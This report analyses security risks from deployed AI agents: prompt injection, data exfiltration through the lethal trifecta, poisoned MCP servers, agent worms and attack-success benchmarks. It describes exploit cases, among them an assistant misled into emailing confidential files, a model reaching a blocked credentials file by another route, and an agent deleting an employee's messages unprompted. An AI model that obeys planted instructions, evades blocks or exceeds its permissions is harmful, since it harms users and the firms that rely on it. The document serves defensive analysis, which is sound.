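# Cybersecurity risks from AI systems already in wide use

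## What the risk is and how a deployed AI system lets an attacker in

Companies, public bodies and individuals now use AI models inside ordinary software such as mail programs, help desks, code editors and payment apps. A deployed AI system is a model in everyday use, together with the software, data and permissions attached to it. Like any software, it has an attack surface, meaning all the points where an attacker could try to get into it or influence it. The cybersecurity risk is that someone will use those points to steal data or money, corrupt records or put a service out of action. This differs from the better-known worry that a future AI will surpass humans and escape their control, because these systems are already on the market and a human attacker is enough to cause the harm.

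Most of these systems are built on large language models, neural networks that continue a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A plain chatbot only returns text to its user. An AI agent also takes actions through tools, such as sending email or running code. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the security engineer Rescorla (2026) explains that a layer of ordinary software around the model, called the wrapper, sends the model the user's request along with a list of the available tools and a description of each. If the model's output contains a specially structured request for a tool, the wrapper runs the tool and passes the result back to the model without notifying the user. This repeats until the model produces an ordinary answer. A tool may only look up a free slot in a calendar, or it may run any command on the user's computer. Adding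 a tool requires no retraining, because the model can work from the tool's description.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data, has made such additions even easier. An MCP server provides one connection, such as to a mail account or a company's code repository, and a user can add several servers from different suppliers.

Personal agents have spread quickly. Meta released Muse in September 2026, and its *Introducing Muse* (2026) presents the agent as secure, private and able to act on its own initiative. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). The number of accounts overstates use, since internal data from a few weeks after the launch showed just over 3 million people giving the agent at least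 one prompt a week, according to The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*. By late October, about a quarter of those who had created a Muse used it daily, as Сизов (2026) reports from Meta's earnings call in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів*. The open-source assistant OpenClaw drew over 114,000 stars (a kind of public bookmark) on the code-sharing site GitHub within two months of its appearance, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*.

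An agent's security risk depends more on what people connect to it than on how many people use it. Сизов writes that users of Meta's Muse connect their email and calendars, and that the agent makes purchases through a connector from Plaid, a company that links payment apps to bank accounts. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, took the email and calendar connections as a sign that people trust Muse's security, but an outsider can learn little about the product from that trust. Meta also has a commercial reason to let the agent make purchases, because it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*).

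### The argument in outline

Organisations and individuals install AI widely, and each installation gives attackers more ways in. People then connect these installations to one another and to the same few suppliers, so a problem in one place can spread to others. The concern is that harm can therefore become serious before any AI is transformative, meaning roughly that it could remake an economy or do most human work.

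An attacker can supply the aims and plans and use the deployed system for access, so the system doesn't need goals of its own. The risk also doesn't depend on a sharp threshold at which AI becomes dangerous. Someone who doubts such thresholds can hold that risk rises gradually with the value of what AI systems can reach and the number of things they connect to. That person may be more worried about the present than someone who watches only for superintelligence.

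Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, contrasts the usual "decisive" hypothesis, in which an extremely powerful AI causes an abrupt catastrophe, with an "accumulative" hypothesis. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions build up and weaken the resilience of economic, political and military systems until a triggering event causes an irrecoverable collapse. Kasirzadeh describes four stages: a small initial failure, its spread along connections, its amplification by feedback, and an abrupt change in the whole system at a critical point. The paper illustrates this partly with cyberattacks. In a scenario set in 2040, criminals break into household devices, breaches that had looked isolated turn out to form a pattern, and networks of hijacked devices attack power grids and communications.

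The scenario is a thought experiment, and Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical points lie and how long the process might take. Its conclusion, that civilisation could end, also goes far beyond what the four-step argument requires. A reader can accept that compromised AI systems might do grave damage to hospitals or banks and still think societies would recover. The assumption that most needs evidence is that fragility rises overall despite local recoveries. In computer security, defenders patch flaws, retire old products and learn from break-ins, and whether flaws accumulate faster than people remove them is an empirical question.

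Another objection is that a new way in does no harm if attackers don't use it. The Federation of American Scientists' *January 2026 AI Cyber Global Risk* (2026) records a meeting of fifty experts from universities, industry and government. They broadly agreed that attackers' own adoption of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals and state-backed groups still relied on deceptive emails, stolen passwords and known software flaws, because these work and pay. For the same reasons, they would leave AI systems alone as long as the older methods take less effort.

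This comfort may be temporary. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a precedent in SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it. Specialists described the attack in the 1990s, but its use peaked only around 2010, when such databases had become a core part of many websites and few of the sites had defences. A decade of break-ins followed before better defaults made the flaw rare. David C fears a similar wave as developers embed generative AI in most applications. The precedent supports both sides to a degree, because mass exploitation came long after the weakness was known and the industry eventually fixed the problem. However, the fix depended on a technical remedy that language models may lack, for reasons discussed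 below.

### Why "before advanced capabilities" is a moving line

The phrase "before advanced AI" meant something different a few years ago. Rescorla's July 2026 survey lists finding software vulnerabilities and proving new mathematical theorems among the things existing general-purpose models can do, and it cites a report from Mozilla that one Anthropic model, Mythos, found 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox. Anyone who wrote in 2023 about the risks that would come before advanced AI would probably have counted such a model as advanced.

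The systems people have installed are more mixed. A business may choose a cheap model because it pays for every request, or a small one to keep data on its own machines, and it may keep a model it has already tested long after a better one appears. The cheapest models run on an ordinary laptop, Rescorla notes, and the best Chinese models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, have historically trailed the leading closed ones by around six months to a year. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. So at any given time, many systems in use have intermediate capability. They do useful work with tools but fall well short of the strongest AI or of general human-level ability. The four-step argument is mainly about these systems.

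Replacing deployed models with stronger ones would help against some kinds of attack, which newer models have resisted better than older ones, but newer models are also more resourceful once an attacker has misled them. Willison describes a November 2025 demonstration on Antigravity, Google's code editor. The editor blocked the model from reading a file of credentials, but the model followed instructions that researchers had planted and reached the file by another route.

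### Target, author and tool

AI plays three roles in cyber risk that are often conflated. It can be the target, when someone attacks a deployed AI system to get at the data, money or machinery behind it. It can be a source of flawed software, when developers put AI-written code into use with unnoticed weaknesses. And it can be the attacker's tool, used to find flaws, write malicious programs or compose convincing fraud. The risk from systems already in wide use comes mainly from the first two roles, because they arise from ordinary adoption by people who mean no harm.

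AI's role as an author of code matters more as it writes more of it. Rescorla gives the example of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, whose developers used an Anthropic model to move it from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Such rewrites can remove whole classes of old flaws. But engineers find it very hard to review so much new AI-written code, so in practice they have to trust it. Rescorla treats the security of large rewrites as an open question.

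The use of AI as an attack tool increases the other risks. An attacker with a capable model can examine more code than any person could, and is likely to find many of the same flaws that defenders find, sometimes before the defenders' repairs reach users. Rescorla's judgement that existing models "can mount sophisticated cyber attacks" is compatible with the January meeting, because the experts there described what attackers had done so far, while Rescorla describes what the models can do six months later. Providers of hosted models try to refuse requests for help with attacks, but users of downloadable models can remove the refusals with little loss of function.

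An AI system may be both a target and a tool in the same incident. An attacker who takes control of a company's coding assistant can then use it from inside the company, where it also writes the company's software.

### The ways in

Security work starts from a threat model, a description of who might attack a system, what they can do, what route they would take and what they want. Rescorla lists five possible sources of attack on a deployed AI system: the company that supplies the model, the sources of its training data, the customers who use it, the outside material that users give it and the outside systems it contacts. Any one of these can make the whole system misbehave, and the parties behind them may not know one another.

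Two public catalogues serve as common threat models. MITRE ATLAS, from the American non-profit MITRE, groups known methods of attacking AI by the attacker's purpose at each stage, from reconnaissance to damage. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a ranked list of the main risks in applications built on language models, with prompt injection first. Such lists help a team check that it has forgotten nothing. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, objects that sorting by type of attack does not show a designer which component is weak or how long an attack may lie dormant. Chu instead divides an agent into seven layers, from the underlying model through memory and tools to governance, and maps the OWASP and ATLAS entries onto them.

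**Prompt injection** is text that makes an AI system follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the system. In the indirect form, the attacker doesn't interact with the system, and the text sits in material the system reads, such as a web page, an email or a job applicant's CV. Willison, who coined the term, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which users get a model to produce something its maker has forbidden. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as a risk of embarrassing answers, although it often harms the user.

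A language model is vulnerable because it has no partition between commands and data. A conventional program can keep the two apart. To prevent SQL injection, for example, the programmer fixes the command in advance, and the database treats whatever the visitor types as data, even if it looks like a command. A language model receives the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the content of a retrieved document as one stream of tokens, and its only operation is to predict the next one. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers do place markers between the parts. The model still processes the whole as a continuous sequence, so text from an untrusted source can imitate text from a trusted one and reduce the weight the model gives to the original instructions.

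Agents make this worse because every tool result goes back into the same stream. Suppose a user asks an agent to research a supplier, and its browsing tool returns a web page. The model then processes the page alongside the user's request when choosing its next action. If the page contains an instruction, the attacker may determine that action. Of 37 papers on such attacks that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 30 were about altering what the system does and only four about extracting secrets.

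Developers can train a model to prioritize its proper instructions, mark outside text more clearly, or screen that text for suspicious content. David C sees all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and outside text on a technology that has none, and thinks it quite possible that no one will ever eliminate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection. Blocking known phrases is especially weak because an attacker can reword the same instruction in endless ways. David C prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that someone without privileges can manipulate into using its own. A designer who takes this view limits what the model is allowed to do instead of looking for a cure.

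**Excessive permissions** increase the damage a successful injection can do. If an agent can read every file and pay any invoice, then in the worst case anyone whose text it reads can do the same. Rescorla recommends assuming that the model is as malicious as possible and relying only on permissions to limit the damage. This also covers accidents. In one case Rescorla cites, an agent began deleting all the messages of a Meta employee who worked on AI safety, with no attacker involved. David C cites a rule from an online exchange between Willison and another developer, that a system handling a party's material should drop to that party's level of privilege. For example, an assistant reading a stranger's email should not be able to open the company's accounts, because the stranger has no right to. This restriction makes agents less useful, since people want them for their wide access.

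An attacker can also act earlier, by **poisoning the training data**. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the open internet, where an attacker can publish material that later makes the model behave badly. Rescorla cites one experiment in which 250 examples were enough. Chu describes a related attack on an agent's long-term memory, in which the agent picks up a hostile document during a routine search, stores something from it, and acts on what it stored weeks later in an unrelated task. Someone investigating that action may find nothing that links it to the document.

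An attacker can get in through **compromised components**, such as models, code libraries or tools that an organisation gets from others. This is called a supply chain attack. MCP has opened a new route for such attacks because the model reads a description of how to use each tool. Chu notes that a malicious MCP server can look legitimate to the agent and use instructions hidden in its tool descriptions to extract sensitive data. The agent's owner may have installed the server in good faith.

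**Ordinary software flaws** are also a risk, because a deployed AI system still depends on servers, passwords and configuration files. In a September 2025 case that Willison summarises, researchers planted instructions in a form that fed the AI sales assistant of Salesforce, a business software company. Salesforce let pages load images only from a list of trusted addresses, but the list still included a domain whose registration had lapsed. The researchers registered that domain, which allowed the misled assistant to send customers' contact data to their server. Salesforce corrected the list and added a further check on outgoing links.

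### An office assistant

Suppose a firm gives its staff an AI assistant that can read email from outside, open private files, and send messages, all of which are reasonable things to want. An attacker emails an employee and includes text addressed to the assistant. When the employee asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant reads the message, and the attacker's text joins the employee's request in the model's single stream. If the model follows the attacker's text, it sends the wrapper a request to open a confidential file, then another to send the contents to an outside address. The wrapper runs both because the assistant has permission to open files and send messages. The attacker gets the file without breaking a password, through actions that the firm had individually allowed.

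In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating outward. The theft needs all three, so the firm can block it by removing any one.

If the assistant stops reading outside mail, the attacker cannot get instructions to the model, provided that no other outside text reaches it, such as shared documents or web pages. If the firm instead removes access to private files, the model may follow the planted instructions but will find nothing worth sending. The firm has to be strict about what counts as private, because the mailbox is full of confidential material too. If the firm removes the assistant's ability to send data out, the assistant may still read the hostile message and open the file, but the contents do not leave the firm.

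Willison thinks that last option usually has the fewest drawbacks, but it takes care because a system can send data in many ways. Even loading an image transmits its web address, which can contain data. In May 2026 Willison reported a flaw of this sort in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its user without asking for approval. When the user opened the message, an image in it could contact an outside server. MCP makes it easy to assemble the full combination by accident. A user might add one server for files and another for mail, with neither supplier aware of the other. Sometimes a single server is enough. Willison cites a reported attack on GitHub's official MCP server, which could read problem reports that any outsider may file, open private code, and submit proposed changes in a way that exposed that code.

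OpenAI offers a version of the third remedy as an optional setting in ChatGPT. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, published in February 2026, presented it as an option for higher-risk users. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page, the setting limits outgoing network requests by replacing live browsing with stored copies of pages and turning off agent mode and deep research. Planted instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers, and OpenAI does not guarantee that no data will escape. Removing one of the three powers stops theft by this route but does not prevent other kinds of harm. An office assistant that cannot send anything may still give its user a false summary, or delete files if it has the ability to do so.

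Willison infers from the existence of Lockdown Mode that ChatGPT's default settings do not protect robustly against a determined data thief. Anthropic has taken a different approach with its programming agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes an automated check that reviews each action in place of the user and blocks the risky ones. In an outside test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against its newest models with this check running. Later the same month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who put its success rate at 80%. A fixed set of test attacks measures resistance only to those attacks, and a real adversary can invent others. A firm that removes one of the assistant's three powers does not have to predict those new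 attacks.

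## How connections and time could make the risk grow

An attacker who takes over one AI office assistant harms one firm. The damage can spread if the assistant passes the attacker's instructions to other agents, or if the attacker reaches many firms through a shared supplier. It can also build up over the years if people deploy flawed software faster than they fix it. A simple mathematical model describes each possibility, but the models' assumptions may not hold.

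### Contagion

An agent worm is a malicious instruction that makes each AI agent it takes over pass it on to others. Its spread resembles that of a disease people can catch again after recovering, which epidemiologists describe with the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible). In each period, say a day, an infected agent contacts k others. A contact infects a susceptible agent with probability β. Owners clean a share γ of the infected agents, which can then catch the infection again, so the average infection lasts 1/γ periods. The reproduction number, R0, is the average number of new infections each infected agent causes when no others are infected yet:

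R0 = kβ/γ

The outbreak dies out if R0 is below 1, but if R0 is above 1, it grows until many contacts are with agents already infected. When a share i of all agents is infected, each infected agent causes kβ(1 − i) new infections per period. Growth stops when this equals γ, at i = 1 − 1/R0.

Suppose ten out of 1,000 agents are infected, each infected agent contacts five others a day, and one in ten of those contacts spreads the infection. The ten make 50 contacts and infect about five more agents a day. If owners clean a quarter of the infected agents each day, they remove two or three, so the number infected grows by about a quarter a day at first. R0 is 5 × 0.1 / 0.25 = 2, and in the long run half the agents are infected at any time, though not always the same ones. If owners clean 60% a day instead, R0 is 0.83, the number infected falls from ten to about nine in a day, and the outbreak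 dies out. Each extra 10 percentage points of daily cleaning lowers the long-run infected share by 20 points, until it reaches zero at 50% cleaning.

Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM were among the first to apply such models to computer viruses. In *Computer Viruses*, White, Kephart and Chess (1995) describe the mechanism using a virus's birth rate (kβ here) and death rate (γ). In a simulation of 100 machines with a birth rate five times the death rate, infections rose and then levelled off. With a birth rate 10% below the death rate, the virus reached a few machines and vanished.

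IBM followed several hundred thousand office PCs for six years, and fewer than 10% of the thousands of known viruses for the DOS operating system ever appeared in a real incident. The successful ones took months or years to become widespread. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) explains that many viruses were below the threshold for an epidemic, and that people exchanged software mostly within small circles, which kept growth slower than exponential. Infection rates in well-protected businesses were surprisingly low, perhaps because staff who found an infected machine also checked its neighbours. The equivalent for AI agents would be to check every agent that had exchanged messages with an infected one.

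Forecasters who ignored such data made poor predictions. The Michelangelo virus was due to erase hard disks on 6 March 1992, and news reports beforehand predicted that it would strike millions of computers. White and colleagues had estimated that about as many machines would lose their disks to the virus that day as to ordinary hardware failure, and no worldwide disaster followed.

AI agents differ from those PCs in ways that mostly favour the attacker. Fixing the flaw that a conventional worm exploits makes a machine immune to it. Prompt injection has no complete fix, as *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) points out, so the assumption that a cleaned agent becomes susceptible again fits rather well. A person with a diskette also infected only one machine at a time, whereas a single server can reach many at once. *Internet Plagues Spread Rapidly* (APS Physics) gives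 this as the reason internet viruses are so hard to eliminate. In networks with a few very highly connected members, the infection threshold can fall towards zero, though defenders can raise it again by protecting those members first.

Wang and Saxena made rough estimates for the early phase of an outbreak. If each message from an infected agent has n readers, and each reader obeys and forwards it with probability p, the average number of new infections is np. The chance q that the outbreak dies out is the smallest solution of q = (1 − p + pq)ⁿ, because every reader must either escape infection or start a chain that dies out. They took p from LivePI, a test of indirect prompt injection in which the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.6, still followed 10.7% of the planted instructions. With ten readers per message, np is 1.07 and one infected agent has a 14% chance of starting an outbreak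 that keeps going. With 20 readers, the chance is 85%. If a developer halves p but customers double the number of agents reading each channel, np stays the same. The true p is probably lower than 10.7%, because the test measured only whether a model obeyed an instruction, and a worm spreads only if the model also forwards it.

The weakest part of the contagion model is its use of one average for every agent and every contact. According to *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks*, Kephart and White's early work assumed that every machine in a network had equal contact with the rest. Real networks are very different. In the AI agent experiment in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), the three largest spreaders directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others, while total infections grew at a roughly constant rate. When a few agents do most of the spreading, most first infections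 die out and an occasional one causes a large outbreak. The chance of infection also changes as an infection passes from agent to agent. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentWorm* that chains of infection weakened as models garbled the text they passed on.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, handle mixed populations with a table of how many infections each type of agent causes among every other type, and calculate R0 from the whole table. By this calculation, a cluster of poorly defended agents that mostly communicate with one another can sustain an infection even if the average agent infects fewer than one other. They also tested agents that inherited harmful work begun by another agent. Across four model set-ups, these agents carried out the harmful action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. This result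 is relevant to β, but it doesn't show how many others a misled agent would contact, whether it would pass the instruction on, or how soon someone would stop it, and Wu and colleagues warn against estimating R0 from it.

Even counting contacts is difficult. Wu and colleagues showed that, in one common setup for testing agents, software containers assigned to separate runs could exchange data over a default network. An owner who counted only the intended links would have found no contacts (k = 0).

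### One provider, many customers

Suppose 100 firms each run their own AI system, and each has an independent 1% chance of a breach in any year. Now suppose all 100 use one provider, which has a 1% chance each year of a breach that exposes every customer. In both cases, an average of one firm a year is breached. With separate systems, at least one firm is breached in 63% of years, but five or more are breached in only about one year in 300, and the chance that all 100 are breached in the same year is 1 in 10²⁰⁰. With the shared provider, all 100 firms are breached together in 1% of years, and none are in the other 99%.

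Systemic cyber risk is the risk that one cyber event harms many organisations or a whole sector at once. A figure for average losses does not show this risk, which matters wherever 100 simultaneous breaches do more than 100 times the harm of one. For example, a hospital whose computers fail can send patients to a neighbouring hospital only if that hospital's computers still work. Customers also learn little from a provider's clean record, since a provider with a 1% yearly risk of a breach has about a 90% chance of going ten years without one.

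*CyberInsecurity* (2003), by the security researcher Dan Geer and six co-authors, argued that because most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating system, one flaw could open nearly all of them to attack. It called this a monoculture, by analogy with farming. *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021), by Kleinberg and Raghavan, modelled decision-makers, such as employers choosing among applicants, who all adopt the same algorithm. It found that their decisions can get worse overall, even without an attacker and even if the algorithm is more accurate than the method each used before. This result concerns the quality of decisions, so it supports the security argument only by analogy.

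The usual reply is that a large provider can secure itself better than 100 small firms could, because it can afford specialists and repairs a flaw once for everyone. Suppose this cuts its yearly risk to 0.2%. The expected number of breached firms then falls from one a year to 0.2, and sharing a provider is the better choice unless a breach harms each firm more than five times as much when all are hit together. That multiple is probably low for a tool that drafts advertisements but could be high for one that hospitals need to admit patients. A provider with many customers is also a more valuable target for attackers, which may offset some of the gain.

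Splitting the firms between two independent providers, each with a 1% risk, cuts the chance of losing all 100 from 1% to 0.01%, although the chance of losing at least 50 rises to about 2%. These figures assume that the providers fail independently. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish reliance on a few cloud and model providers from the tendency of agents trained on similar data to act alike. A second provider protects against an outage at the first, but if both providers' models behave alike, the same input may mislead both.

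There is some evidence that different language models make the same mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

Wang and Saxena's experiment shows how this could do damage without any agent infecting another. They gave models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google 300 shares in a company and a false report that regulators were investigating it. DeepSeek's and Google's models sold every time and OpenAI's sold in 77% of cases, nearly always all 300 shares. In a simulated market whose agents followed these responses, the false report caused a crash (a fall of at least 5%) in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% with 200 and all runs with 300. With 200 agents from a mix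 of the three companies' models, the figure was also 92%.

Variety helped in other ways. When 400 agents traded on their own schedules instead of a common one, a crash followed in 13% of runs, but with 600 agents the rate was back to 97%. OpenAI's model also held its shares after two famous hoaxes, usually because the news needed confirmation, while the other two models usually sold. Mixing suppliers therefore protects against some shocks, but it is hard to know in advance which ones.

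A shared safeguard can also be a common weakness. When every simulated agent had a standing order to sell after a 3% loss, the first sales pushed the price down to the next agents' limits, and the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. A rule outside the model that froze new orders after a sharp drop worked far better, limiting the average fall after the false report to 1.1% instead of about 9.6%. The simulated market was as shallow as the market for a thinly traded stock. In deeper markets, the number of agents needed to cause a crash rose roughly in proportion to the depth.

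The least realistic assumption in the 100-firm example is that a breach of the provider exposes every customer. An attacker inside the provider's servers might do that, but one who has only found a weakness in the provider's model still has to deliver hostile text to each firm, and firms that restrict what their agents can do will lose less. If a breach exposed only 30 of the 100 customers, the expected loss would fall to 0.3 firms a year. Most real dependence lies between the two extremes, and working out where requires a map of who relies on whom, including the suppliers' own suppliers.

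### Other ways for interacting systems to fail

The simulated sellers responded in similar ways to the same false report, though they were not infected and had no common owner. Wang and Saxena list six channels through which one agent can affect others: shared inputs, shared models, messages between agents, a shared environment such as market prices, shared memory and tools, and people who copy one agent's output to where another will read it. Messages and shared memory spread harm only if the receiving agent comes under the attacker's influence. The other four can also spread harm through agents that are working correctly. For example, if an agent invents a court case and a lawyer cites it in good faith, the next agent to read the filing may repeat it. Searching for infected agents would not catch this error, but requiring someone to look up every citation would.

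*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) lists 17 risks in seven categories, including risks outside security. The list draws on earlier research and two invented scenarios, one about an electricity grid and the other about welfare offices. It includes herding, tacit collusion (agents keeping prices high without agreeing to), overly tight coupling between systems, and early mistakes that later decisions reinforce.

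The taxonomy's 17 entries are ways a group of agents can fail while each member does its job. None is named for an outside attacker, but an attacker can set off several of them on purpose. For instance, if agents tend to herd, a false headline may be enough to make them start a sell-off, and an attacker who had bet on a fall in the price would profit. The taxonomy is a useful checklist for designers of such systems, but it gives no probabilities, so the number of entries doesn't show how large the risk is.

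### A growing stock of flaws

The risk can grow over time even where agents never exchange messages. New code adds to the total number of flaws in the software in use, and repairs reduce it. Suppose an industry writes a million lines of code a year with one serious flaw in every thousand lines, which adds 1,000 flaws a year. If AI tools then triple the amount of code and halve the flaw rate, the industry adds 3,000,000 × 0.0005 = 1,500 flaws a year, 50% more than before, even though each line is less likely to contain one. The flaw rate would have to fall to a third of its original level to keep the number of new flaws at 1,000 a year.

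The number of unrepaired flaws depends on how quickly developers fix them. If developers repair a quarter of them each year, the total levels off at 4,000 with the 1,000 new flaws a year that appeared before the change, and at 6,000 with the 1,500 a year that appear after it. Repairing 37.5% a year would bring the total back to 4,000. But if a fixed number of specialists can repair only 1,000 flaws a year, the backlog keeps growing by 500 a year.

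AI can speed up repair as well as coding. A capable model can find many old flaws, as one did in Firefox, but someone must then write and test each fix, and users must install it. Before they do, an attacker can study the published fix to learn where the flaw is.

If coding agents copy flawed patterns from existing programs, the flaws already in use will create new ones. If every 100 flaws produced ten copies a year, a stock of unrepaired flaws that would have settled at 6,000 would settle at 10,000 instead. The model fits prompt injection poorly because developers cannot fully repair it. The stock of prompt injection flaws shrinks only when owners withdraw a system or restrict what it can access.

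The stock model's main weakness is that it counts all flaws equally. A thousand flaws in a program that no outsider can reach may matter less than one in a mail server. IBM's records show a similar unevenness among viruses, ten of which caused more than two-thirds of the incidents in a year when thousands were known. If attackers already have more usable flaws than they have time to exploit, a larger stock may change little. Break-ins could also rise while the number of flaws falls, if AI makes the remaining ones easier to find.

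### Whether small harms add up to a collapse

The accumulative hypothesis describes the most serious form of this build-up, in which many small disruptions, rather than one decisive event, lead to collapse. Kasirzadeh compares the process to the rise of greenhouse gases, where each emission seems minor.

Greenhouse gases accumulate because people emit them faster than natural processes remove them. Security flaws likewise accumulate only if people introduce them faster than they fix them. That may well be true of the household devices in Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, since few people think to update appliances such as refrigerators. Flaws don't build up this way in a cloud service that its provider can correct for all customers in one afternoon.

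The hypothesis also requires an abrupt change at some critical point, which the plain SIS model doesn't produce. Just past the threshold, at an R0 of 1.1, only 9% of agents are infected in the long run. A sudden jump requires some further feedback, which could plausibly arise if the people who clean infected systems become overwhelmed.

Suppose the agents in the earlier example still have five contacts a day and a 10% chance of infection at each. Their owners clean 60% of infected agents a day while fewer than a tenth are infected, but only 25% above that level because they can't keep up. Small outbreaks die out, so the network looks safe. If a breach at a shared provider then infects a fifth of the agents at once, cleaning slows, R0 rises from 0.83 to 2, and the infection spreads to half of all agents and stays there. Over the years, a growing backlog of flaws could occupy the same staff,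 so a smaller breach would be enough to overwhelm them.

The cyber part of Kasirzadeh's argument is coherent up to this point. Slow erosion, a trigger and an abrupt change can follow from ordinary assumptions, but nobody has measured the quantities that would show how close real networks are to such a change.

The last step, from abrupt change to a collapse without recovery, does not follow. Owners in the example can disconnect agents. If they cut contacts from five a day to two, R0 falls to 0.8 even with slow cleaning, and the infection dies out. They can also restore data from backups, at a cost. Permanent harm would have to come from events outside the computers in the meantime, such as deaths during a long power cut. For an entire civilisation to fail, many essential services would have to stay down for longer than people could manage without them. Besides cyberattacks, Kasirzadeh's account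 of collapse includes mass manipulation, surveillance, economic upheaval and loss of trust. Whether those would remove society's means of recovery depends on politics and economics, which a model of infected agents does not cover.

Disconnecting the agents is a remedy only while people can do without them for a time. A firm that has used an AI system for one year can probably return to its old procedures for a week. After ten years, the staff who knew those procedures may have left.

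## Laboratory attacks on single AI systems

The spread of an agent worm and the damage an attacker can do to a firm through its AI office assistant both depend partly on how readily an agent follows planted instructions. Researchers estimate this by attacking agents under controlled conditions. Attack success rates published in 2026 range from zero to 100%, depending largely on the model, the attacker's goal and the number of attempts.

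### How a test works

The tester gives an agent an ordinary task, such as summarising a mailbox, and places hostile text in something the agent will read. The tester then records whether the agent does what the attacker wanted. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which it does.

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, became a standard test of this kind. It simulates banking, travel booking, an office workspace and the chat service Slack, and pairs each user task with several attacker goals. The banking part has 16 user tasks and nine attacker goals, which gives 144 test cases.

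Tests differ in what they count as a successful attack. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (Hao and Tan, 2026) relies on logs of what the tools did, because an agent's own report can omit or misdescribe its actions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) usually also requires the agent's final reply to conceal the attack, since a user who notices something odd can step in. This stricter definition produces lower success rates.

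Test scores also depend on which attacks are used. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated attacker called Shade, built by the security firm Gray Swan. The firm collected 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents, found a point in each where any outsider could have inserted text, and replayed the session from there with text generated by Shade. Shade was trained against Anthropic's Claude models, so the report advises caution when comparing models' scores. Another company's model may look safer than it is because Shade has never been trained against it.

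### The number of attempts

A success rate normally describes a single attempt, but an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At 1% per attempt, the chance is about 10% over ten attempts and 63% over 100.

Repeated attacks on the same system are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a Gray Swan test in which "very strong" attacks succeeded against the model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have been 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The model probably resists every attack in some situations and fails quickly in others, so many of the extra attempts achieve nothing.

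An attacker can also test attempts privately on their own copy of a product and send out an attack only once it works. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report for Claude Fable 5.1, points out that an attacker could send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that summarises it. If those agents all use one model, the thousand attempts will mostly succeed or fail together. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

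### Older and smaller models

The highest attack success rates come from the kind of model a business might choose to save money or keep data on its own machines. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of attack on nine freely downloadable models, using AgentDojo's banking tasks. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The agents took the attacker's action in 82% to 100% of cases, usually in the step right after reading the hostile text.

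Hao and Tan tested four older OpenAI models, including GPT-4o, on email, document and cryptocurrency tasks with tools connected through MCP. Attacks succeeded in 31.9% of 2,579 completed runs. Instructions hidden in images worked best, at 38.7%, followed by malicious MCP servers at 34.5% and altered tool descriptions at 22.6%. Attacks that combined several steps succeeded less often than simple ones (27.3% against 36.5%), perhaps because each step gave the agent another chance to fail. Hao and Tan deliberately built common developer mistakes into the servers, so 31.9% is an estimate for older models used with carelessly built servers.

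*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) compares how small and large models handle compliance documents that contain planted instructions. The attacks' average success rate was between 84% and 90% against three small open models, 55.8% against GPT-4o and 10.7% against the much newer Claude Sonnet 5.

### Public contests and the newest models

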